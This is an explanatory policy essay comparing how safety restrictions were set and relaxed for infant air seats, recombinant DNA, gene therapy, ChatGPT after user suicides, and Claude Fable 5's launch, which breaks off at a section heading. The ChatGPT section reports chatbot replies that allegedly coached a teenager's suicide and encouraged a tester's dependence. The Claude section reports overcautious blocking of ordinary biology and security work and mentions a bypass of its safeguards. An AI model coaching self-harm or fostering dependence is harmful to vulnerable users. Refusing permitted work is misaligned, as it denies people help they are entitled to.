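American children under two may fly on an adult's lap, an exception to the seat-belt rules that dates from 1953. For decades the NTSB has pressed the FAA to change this, because no adult can hold on to a baby in a crash. A 1996 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *H.R. 1309, Child Safety Restraint Systems Requirement on Commercial Aircraft* (1997), shows how strong the emotional case was. David and Kathleen Tourtellotte testified about a flight that July on which an engine exploded and killed two people in the row in front of them. They had argued beforehand about paying $200 for a seat for their daughter. Debris landed on her car seat, and they believed the seat had saved her life.

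The FAA agreed that infants were safer in child seats but opposed requiring them because parents would have to buy another ticket and some would drive instead. In 1995 it estimated that a requirement would save five infants over ten years but cause 82 extra deaths among families who switched to other transport. It later considered a rule, then abandoned the plan in 2005 for the same reason, as Defense Daily's *Child Restraint Systems Not To Be Mandated* reports.

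The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) calculates that child seats would have saved three infants in airline accidents since late 1979, none of them since 1994. Because flying had become much safer, the FAA expected that requiring child seats would save at most one infant in ten years.

Families with a baby averaged 2.2 other travellers, so one more ticket would raise their fares by 45% (1 / 2.2). About 80 million such families would fly over the decade, counting each one-way trip separately. The FAA assumed that a third of those on short trips would drive, and fewer on longer ones:

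| Trip length (miles) | Share of all air trips | Families who switch to driving | Trips moved to the road | Typical distance (miles) | Extra vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 21.9% | 33.3% | 5.83 million | 347 | 2.02 billion |
| 500–749 | 14.7% | 22% | 2.58 million | 618 | 1.60 billion |
| 750–999 | 17.7% | 15% | 2.12 million | 883 | 1.87 billion |
| 1,000–1,499 | 19.8% | 5% | 0.79 million | 1,134 | 0.90 billion |
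| Total | 74.0% | | 11.33 million | | 6.39 billion |

Cars and other light vehicles on the main highways between cities had 11.4 deaths per billion vehicle-miles. The FAA doubled this rate because a family car holds twice as many people as the average car, then cut it by roughly half because passengers are safer than drivers and parents drive more carefully. It then added a small amount for pedestrians and cyclists, which brought the rate to 11.3. Over 6.39 billion miles, that rate amounts to 72 deaths, compared with one infant saved.

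The switching rates in the table are guesses, informed by how many people already drive each distance. By the FAA's other figures, though, the requirement would cause more deaths than it prevented if as few as one family in 500 switched to driving.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, had reached a similar conclusion with assumptions more favorable to the rule. They used an older, higher rate of airline deaths, so they estimated that child seats would save 0.4 children a year, and they assumed that parents drive more safely than the FAA had assumed. Even so, they found that the rule would increase total deaths if more than about 5 to 10% of families switched from flying to driving. They also calculated that if nobody switched and the extra seat cost $200 a trip, each life saved would cost about $1.3 billion.

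The NTSB replied that airlines would never let so many customers leave and would offer cheap seats for infants. An airline industry representative had told Congress much the same in 1990. The FAA answered that no airline had committed to such discounts, and that its 1995 model predicted 17 extra deaths even if infants flew at a quarter of the normal fare. Representative Peter DeFazio asked how many passengers the FAA had surveyed for that model, which had cost $190,000, and an official said none. Newman and colleagues doubted that a survey would have helped much, since parents might not do what they said they would.

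The NTSB also rejected the FAA's preferred alternative of encouraging parents to use child seats voluntarily. Its witness at the 1996 hearing said that only about 15% of children were properly restrained in cars before states made restraints compulsory, compared with 80% afterwards. This supports the claim that compulsion works, but it does not answer the objection about driving, because a car seat does not require another ticket.

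A fairer complaint is that the FAA seldom applied this test to other rules. Jim Lightfoot, the congressman behind the 1996 bill, asked how many lives compulsory life rafts had saved recently and suspected there were none. The FAA's witness, Peggy Gilligan, replied that most rules add only cents to a fare because all passengers share the cost, so they divert hardly anyone from flying. That is reasonable for life rafts, but baggage screening took passengers' time as well as their money and apparently did divert people.

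The FAA's estimate of 72 deaths is unreliable, but its decision not to require child seats for infants was probably right, because the benefit of requiring them was so small that the deaths from very little extra driving would outweigh it. The agency kept to that decision for years despite opposition from parents whose child had been rescued and from the government's own accident investigators. This was easier because Congress had told the FAA to study whether travelers would switch to other transport, and because the agency could weigh infants' lives against other lives instead of against ticket prices.

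Both sides of the debate over requiring child seats still lack basic data. *Collective Wisdom* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that 6.3 million children under two flew on American airlines in 2009, but the FAA did not know how many sat in child seats. In 2021 the NTSB asked the FAA to study why caregivers do or do not use them. Such a study might help more parents to use child seats voluntarily, but it would not show how many families would drive instead if they had to buy another ticket.

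## Genetic engineering rules that were relaxed within a decade

Biologists restricted genetic engineering in the 1970s before it had hurt anyone. The rules were strict, and for thirty months nobody managed to change them. Then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, relaxed them in five main steps between December 1978 and April 1982. Genetic engineering had no victims whose families could defend the rules, as bereaved families defend the 1,500-hour rule for pilots. Some of the scientists it restricted also sat on the committee that could recommend loosening the rules.

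### The pause and the meeting at Asilomar

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA joined from different organisms. A scientist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, and splices in a gene from, say, a frog. The loop goes back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) adds that most people entering the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about handling germs.

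In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

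About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers had asked for the benefits of the research to be played down, and David Baltimore opened the meeting by saying that discussing the hazards mattered more. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers alarmed the scientists with talk of negligence suits and government inspectors. The next morning, the scientists voted to resume most of the work under safeguards, with four or five dissenting. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg were among them. Watson had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause but now wanted it to end without such detailed rules, and Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become fixed in law.

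### Containment levels and banned experiments

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Each permitted experiment had to meet a level of physical containment, meaning the laboratory's barriers, and a level of biological containment, meaning how poorly the bacteria would survive if they escaped. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four physical levels:

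| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

The biological levels ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK1, scientists used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. At EK2, they used a version of K-12 that they had weakened, for instance by making it dependent on nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory or unable to survive sunlight. No more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so up to about 10,000 might survive if someone poured it down a sink. EK3 required tests in animals or people to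 confirm that the weakened strain was as weak as it appeared.

Cloning random pieces of human or monkey DNA usually required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, and very few P4 laboratories existed. The guidelines banned outright cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs, cloning genes for powerful toxins, making plant diseases more virulent, releasing engineered organisms outdoors, and giving germs resistance to useful drugs if they were not known to acquire it naturally.

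The rules could be very inconvenient. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human insulin gene in its P4 laboratory. They failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. A rival group working with Genentech had already made bacteria produce human insulin from genes it had assembled chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently.

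### Thirty months without a change

Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, thought the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months, but they contained no procedure for revision. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he says the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

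Environmental law added to the delay by requiring NIH to publish an assessment of the guidelines' effects, which took until October 1977. In May 1977 the campaign group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another plaintiff sued to block NIH's main experiment on the research's risks. A court rejected the second suit in March 1978. Fredrickson remarks in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar rules themselves made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

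Scientists could still study E. coli K-12 without adding dangerous genes. In British tests presented at Asilomar, volunteers had swallowed K-12, which soon disappeared from their intestines and seldom passed plasmids to other bacteria. Other researchers had given K-12 genes from the dysentery bacterium and failed to make it cause disease. In June 1977, infection experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed such evidence and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

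In 1974, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, went further than Berg and sent hundreds of scientists a 16-page memorandum favouring tighter limits. He then developed the first crippled strain that NIH approved for EK2. In April 1977, after years of testing these bacteria, he wrote to Fredrickson that he now considered nearly all experiments with K-12 safe. Because he had supported tighter limits, his letter is better evidence than the same opinion from someone who had always disliked the rules.

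### Five relaxations

The committee began work on a revision in January 1977, but the new guidelines came out only in December 1978, after two public hearings and a review by the health secretary's lawyers. They also changed how NIH could make later revisions. Anyone could now propose a change. NIH had to publish it at least 30 days before an open meeting of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which voted on it, and an NIH official then made the final decision. Talbot reports that NIH amended the guidelines about every three months from then on. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces the larger changes:

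| Date | What loosened | Main grounds | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and none required for the least risky | Falmouth workshop and later meetings on viruses and plant diseases | NIH director, with the health secretary's department |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, often with notice only to a local committee | Falmouth evidence and tests with a mouse virus | NIH director, advised by the committee |
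| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host organisms, and less paperwork | Experience and continuing risk studies | NIH director, advised by the committee |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | Experience, and a letter from local safety committees | NIH, after a committee vote |
| April 1982 | Case-by-case review in place of outright bans | Further experience without harm | Acting NIH director, after a 17–3 committee vote |

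About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used the K-12 strain of E. coli, so when the National Institutes of Health exempted most K-12 experiments from its safety guidelines in 1981, most of the field was freed from them. This was seven years after scientists had agreed to pause some recombinant DNA research.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not catch the virus from the bacteria, although polyoma normally infects mice very easily. *Science* published the results in March 1979, after the first relaxation of the rules, so they could support only the relaxations of 1980 and later.

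Talbot says that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard. Strict rules alone cannot explain that record, because NIH was relaxing them in steps, and at each step laboratories gained experience working with less protection. Such evidence is hard to gather when a restriction stays fixed.

### A funding condition instead of a law

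The guidelines bound only institutions that took money from NIH or, later, other federal agencies. Companies could follow them voluntarily, and most apparently did. NIH could still enforce them against researchers it funded. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA, and NIH cut back his grants.

Congress nearly turned the guidelines into law. Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, though Fredrickson counts 12 for the whole two-year Congress. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have banned the research until someone had assessed its risks. Four congressional committees held hearings, scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A narrower bill in 1980 to make companies notify the government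 of their work also failed.

If Congress had fixed containment levels in a statute, relaxing them would have required another act of Congress, as it does for the 1,500-hour rule for pilots. NIH would also have found it harder to make small changes every few months. But the failure to pass a law did not by itself make the rules flexible. The 1976 guidelines were not law, yet they did not change until NIH wrote a procedure for changing them, and a law could have allowed an agency to adjust the details.

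### Scientists judging their own risks

During the Asilomar meeting, the group Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely by themselves. The critics had a point about incentives. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists held $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects, and that junior Harvard staff risked their careers by objecting to senior colleagues' research. It quoted Rowe, then a member of the advisory committee, on what the technique meant to young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it." Rowe also helped run the polyoma tests, which the committee later relied on.

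The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of a 1976 meeting at which virologists planned those tests. In a column for Grist, Donella Meadows describes how they chose weakened bacteria even though some thought a sturdier, disease-causing strain made more scientific sense. One virologist said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Meadows concludes that they rigged the test and buried the finding that some animals developed tumours. The charge that they buried the finding goes too far, because *Science* published the team's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979.

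The choice of bacteria is a more serious problem. Testing weakened bacteria was a reasonable way to check the experiments the guidelines allowed, but it could not show what a hardier strain would do. The results were also only indirect evidence for the 1981 exemption, which covered ordinary K-12. The tests in which people had swallowed K-12 were more relevant to that decision.

Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* that the science remained uncertain throughout and that the interests of the new biotechnology industry, among others, shaped the decisions. Scientists had treated the issue as a technical one from the start, and the Falmouth experts answered a narrow question about one strain of bacteria. Peterson lists other fears from the early 1970s, such as bacteria that make animal proteins and provoke the body to attack its own proteins. In June 1982, the committee also declined to ban using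 recombinant DNA for biological weapons, on the grounds that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered it.

But people with less to gain from the research also accepted it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents investigated. The panel included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. Britain's advisory body, which included trade unionists representing laboratory workers, also relaxed its rules.

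The advisory committee also became less dominated by scientists. In December 1978 the health secretary appointed 14 new members, six of them not biologists. In 1981 Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The enlarged committee eventually backed a rival plan from Susan Gottesman that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

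### Was the caution worth it?

LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most. He considers the original caution sensible, since nobody in 1975 could estimate the danger, and blames much of the delay on the lack of a procedure for revising the guidelines. As a former member, he had reason to judge the committee kindly. It is also hard to estimate how many treatments were lost because basic research was delayed. But even Maxine Singer, one of the first to call for caution, complained by early 1979 that the rules were loosening too slowly.

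The fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting revived the argument. That meeting had concentrated on accidents and left deliberate misuse aside. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a two-part podcast from the Science History Institute, examines whether scientists had a duty to consider how others might use their work. When scientists met at Asilomar again in February 2025, they discussed "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Two months earlier, a group of 38 scientists had warned that such bacteria might evade human immune systems and had asked colleagues not to make them. Loosening restrictions step by step is harder to justify for these bacteria, because a single escape might be irreversible.

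### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

In the 1980s, the advisory committee began reviewing proposals to put genes into patients. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* dates this change to 1983 and 1984, and the first authorised experiment took place in 1990. The FDA also had to approve each trial, so researchers faced two federal reviews. In July 1996, NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approvals to the FDA, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). Walters reports that several groups opposed this, including the American Society for Microbiology. NIH kept a smaller committee that could discuss trials in public but, from 1997, could no longer approve or reject them.

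Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had an inherited liver disorder that diet and drugs kept mostly under control. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors injected him with a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted severely, and he died four days later. The FDA found that the researchers had treated him even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and that they had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, held shares in a company with an interest in the research.

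The FDA halted the institute's trials in January 2000. When NIH asked other researchers about trials using the same kind of virus, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly as the rules required. In March the agencies announced closer monitoring of gene therapy trials. That October NIH barred researchers from enrolling patients until the advisory committee had finished its review, which restored some of the influence the committee had lost in 1997.

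Investors and many researchers left gene therapy, only partly because of the new oversight. In a French trial, the treatment restored the immune systems of most of the children but gave several of them leukaemia, and one died. The FDA suspended nearly 30 American trials in January 2003 after the second leukaemia case. The science had to improve regardless of what regulators did. Wilson's laboratory turned to a different family of viruses. One of them became the basis for Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

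An outside panel made it easier to relax the extra review. In December 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended that NIH's advisory committee review only exceptional trials. NIH accepted the recommendation in 2014 and added it to its guidelines in 2016. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA proposed ending the extra review entirely, and it ended in April 2019, almost twenty years after Gelsinger's death.

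The DNA guidelines exempted most experiments within five years of publication. An official who relaxed them did not have to explain the decision to a dead patient's father, as an official who relaxed gene therapy review might. But loosening gene therapy rules more slowly was reasonable even without fear of blame, because gene therapy had killed people and could do so again, whereas years of laboratory work with DNA had not caused the feared epidemic. NIH's decision in 2019 was also easier than it might seem, because the FDA and local safety committees still had to review new trials.

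## ChatGPT's restrictions after user suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, that August. Over the next fourteen months, OpenAI tightened its rules for people in distress and for teenagers, while promising adults more freedom. As with gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death, a bereaved family could explain the harm that too little caution had done. But OpenAI should have found it easier than NIH did to loosen its rules, because it could change them without a vote or public hearing and many of its customers disliked them.

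### The Raine suit and the first restrictions

The parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and defective design. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the parents' side, ChatGPT encouraged Adam's plans and gave him detailed instructions in his last hours. The parents also argue, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports, that OpenAI could already stop dangerous conversations, because ChatGPT blocked requests for copyrighted material but let conversations about self-harm continue. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and told the court that November that the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

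OpenAI already had a restriction of the kind the parents wanted. Since early 2023, it had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and direct people to helplines. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the suit, OpenAI admitted that this training could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might name a hotline at the first mention of suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI's *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers, also sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was.

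OpenAI quickly introduced new measures. On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun passing conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it was putting teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. In August it had said that it did not report users at risk of suicide to the police, out of respect for their privacy. Now it said it might contact the police about a teenager in acute distress if it could not reach a parent. By the end of September, parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive alerts.

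### Altman's promise to relax

On 14 October, seven weeks after the suit, Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen its restrictions "in most cases". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* reproduces the post. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this left it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without such problems. Few officials in the earlier cases acknowledged the lost benefits of a restriction so openly or so soon. Altman said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions because it had new tools and had mitigated the serious problems.

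The main evidence for that came from a model update that OpenAI released on 3 October (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.35 million people a week, based on the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported the following February. The update cut the share of replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines in such conversations by an estimated 65%. On a deliberately difficult automated test, compliance rose from 77% to 91%.

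Clinicians also found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental-health topics they rated, so even experts often differ about the right reply. All these figures measure how well ChatGPT followed the guidelines, but supporting Altman's claim would require evidence that fewer people came to harm.

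OpenAI kept part of the promise with GPT-5.1, released in November, which was warmer by default and let users choose among several personalities. Altman did not say which restrictions he meant, so it is hard to tell what else the company relaxed. The changes it later described for people in crisis all added protection. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support.

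In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations that the model can consult in later ones. A question that seems harmless on its own may seem less so if the user spoke of suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests spanning several conversations. ChatGPT therefore became more cautious with suicidal users, even though its tone had loosened within months of the Raine suit.

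### Adult mode

Altman's October post also promised erotica for verified adults from December. This would have removed a rule that the suicides had not caused, since OpenAI had restricted sexual content well before the Raine suit. OpenAI first postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again in early March, telling Axios that other work mattered to more users. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

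The company's advisers had objected more strongly. Hours before Altman's October post, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight experts on wellbeing and AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the members unanimously opposed the plan in January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access. One member, citing users who had died after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway.

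On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. It adds that some staff doubted the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

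The deaths seem to have made this unrelated restriction harder to remove. They shaped the advisers' warning, and OpenAI listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business the same week it shelved the plan. But the filtering problem would have justified a delay even if nobody had sued, so fear of blame was not the only obstacle. The investors' view may have mattered most, because OpenAI had been willing to overrule its advisers two months earlier.

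### Rules for minors

For teenagers, every major change to the safety rules was a tightening:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls, including alerts about acute distress |
| January 2026 | Age prediction, with limits on graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and romantic, sexual or violent role play |
| July 2026 | More frequent reminders to take a break, and alerts to parents when OpenAI closes a linked account over violence |
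| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, which must not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings |
| October 2026 | Less practical information about weapons and security systems, with the rollout due in the following weeks |

Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* that OpenAI automatically gives the teen version to anyone who enters an age of 13 to 17 and anyone its software judges to be under 18. This version includes a study mode that guides students through a problem instead of just answering it.

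OpenAI resisted one much larger restriction, keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compared this to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, and reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT used it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, and usage figures do not show how much teenagers benefit.

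The limits on weapons information apply even when a teenager's question seems harmless, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Some of the October rules also cover adults. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the detail is available elsewhere online. Historians and teachers therefore lose a convenient source, although a determined attacker can still look up the same detail. The rule may still do some good if it stops a chatbot from helping someone fixated on violence compare attacks and plan one.

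OpenAI also said ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that fixate on violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company reported more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter but did not break them down by outcome. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how many referrals prevented violence and how many sent officers to someone harmless. OpenAI plans to publish a fuller report in early 2027.

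### Whether the restrictions made users safer

By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death. By October at least a dozen suits alleged that it had fuelled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. If their claims are true, these suits are evidence that ChatGPT had too few restrictions, but a case about an older version is weak evidence about later safeguards. One family's suit alleges that in late 2025, after the first round of restrictions, ChatGPT became "a frighteningly effective suicide coach" to a man named Austin.

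Better evidence on the teen version comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families. Its researchers had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, so they could repeat the same prompts once ChatGPT for Teens arrived. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

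*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) compares ChatGPT's replies before and after teen mode launched. When clinical reviewers thought a reply should include a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% of the time afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. However, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

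Alerts to parents also failed when testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour on newly linked accounts. The four alerts the testers received all came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a new account, but Fowler says they also failed well after that.

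The comparison cannot prove that the teen version made ChatGPT worse in a crisis, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the system in the same weeks. The tests also cannot show what happened to real teenagers. The institute takes money from some AI companies whose products it reviews, though it says they have no influence over its ratings. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that adding restrictions improves safety.

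In the tests, ChatGPT followed the ban on sexual role play but broke the rule against encouraging dependence. When a tester mentioned friends who thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The system only has to recognise a topic to follow a ban on it, whereas helping a suicidal teenager requires judgement about a person over a long conversation. A company can add restrictions that help its defence in court more than they help its users, just as some doctors order scans for fear of being sued.

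### What users lose

OpenAI concedes that it must flag some harmless conversations to catch a useful share of dangerous ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and 1% of everyone else. With 900 million users a week, it would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 9 million. OpenAI has not published the real rates. A wrong flag does little harm if it sends the user to a more careful model, but it may do a lot if ChatGPT then refuses to discuss their grief or their medication.

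OpenAI has published one relevant test, which checked whether its safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse. Users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is reassuring on one narrow measure, but an average over everyday chats would hide a loss to the few people who wanted to talk about something painful.

Some research suggests that people in distress can benefit from chatbots. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. People with depression who used it for four weeks reported that their symptoms fell by 51% on average, much more than in the group still waiting for access. But researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and treatments usually look better when compared with a waiting list than with another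 treatment. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey may have missed people who did badly with Replika and had already stopped using it.

Neither study involved ChatGPT or compared a stricter chatbot with a looser one, so neither can show how much users lose because of ChatGPT's restrictions. OpenAI could measure this by giving randomly chosen users slightly different rules and asking them later how they were doing. But if a user given the looser rules died, the company would have to explain to a court why it had assigned them.

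### Predicting age to relax rules for adults

OpenAI began using age prediction across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as their stated age, the account's age and the times they are usually active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the stricter rules for minors. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

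TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults soon complained of being put in ChatGPT's teen version. They particularly disliked having to give more personal details to correct OpenAI's mistake. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may also move someone to the teen version after they have used the adult version for some time, but it stops guessing a user's age once they have verified it.

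The main problem for adult mode was the opposite error, mistaking minors for adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors this way. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The Next Web instead gives an error rate of about 10% of users, but that figure may refer to minors, since misjudging 10% of adults would affect some 80 million people a week.

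About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate means the system mistakes 12 million of them for adults. The harm depends on how OpenAI uses the prediction. If OpenAI only adds protections for users it identifies as minors, the 12 million are no worse off than before age prediction. If it also unlocks erotica for users it identifies as adults, they are exposed to content the old rule blocked. OpenAI could miss fewer minors by treating more doubtful cases as children, but each additional 1% of adults it mistook for minors would be about 8 million people.

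Common Sense Media's tests suggest that the system still misses minors. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. The system relies partly on long-term habits, so a week may be too short for it to identify a minor, but a child in danger may need protection sooner.

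Age prediction is therefore more useful for adding protection than for deciding who doesn't need it. Verified age would be a safer basis for looser rules, just as background checks allow some airline passengers to keep their shoes on at security. But adults who want to discuss something embarrassing or painful may not want to show a company their face first.

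## The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

OpenAI wrote most of ChatGPT's new restrictions after users had died, but Anthropic restricted its Claude Fable 5 model before anyone had reported harm from it, much as biologists had restricted genetic engineering. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and much ordinary security work, and admitted that the restrictions were stricter than ideal. Three days later the US government imposed export controls over a reported bypass of the restrictions, and Anthropic tightened them further. By November, according to its own figures, Anthropic had removed most of the blocking.

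### Classifiers, fallbacks and the safety margin

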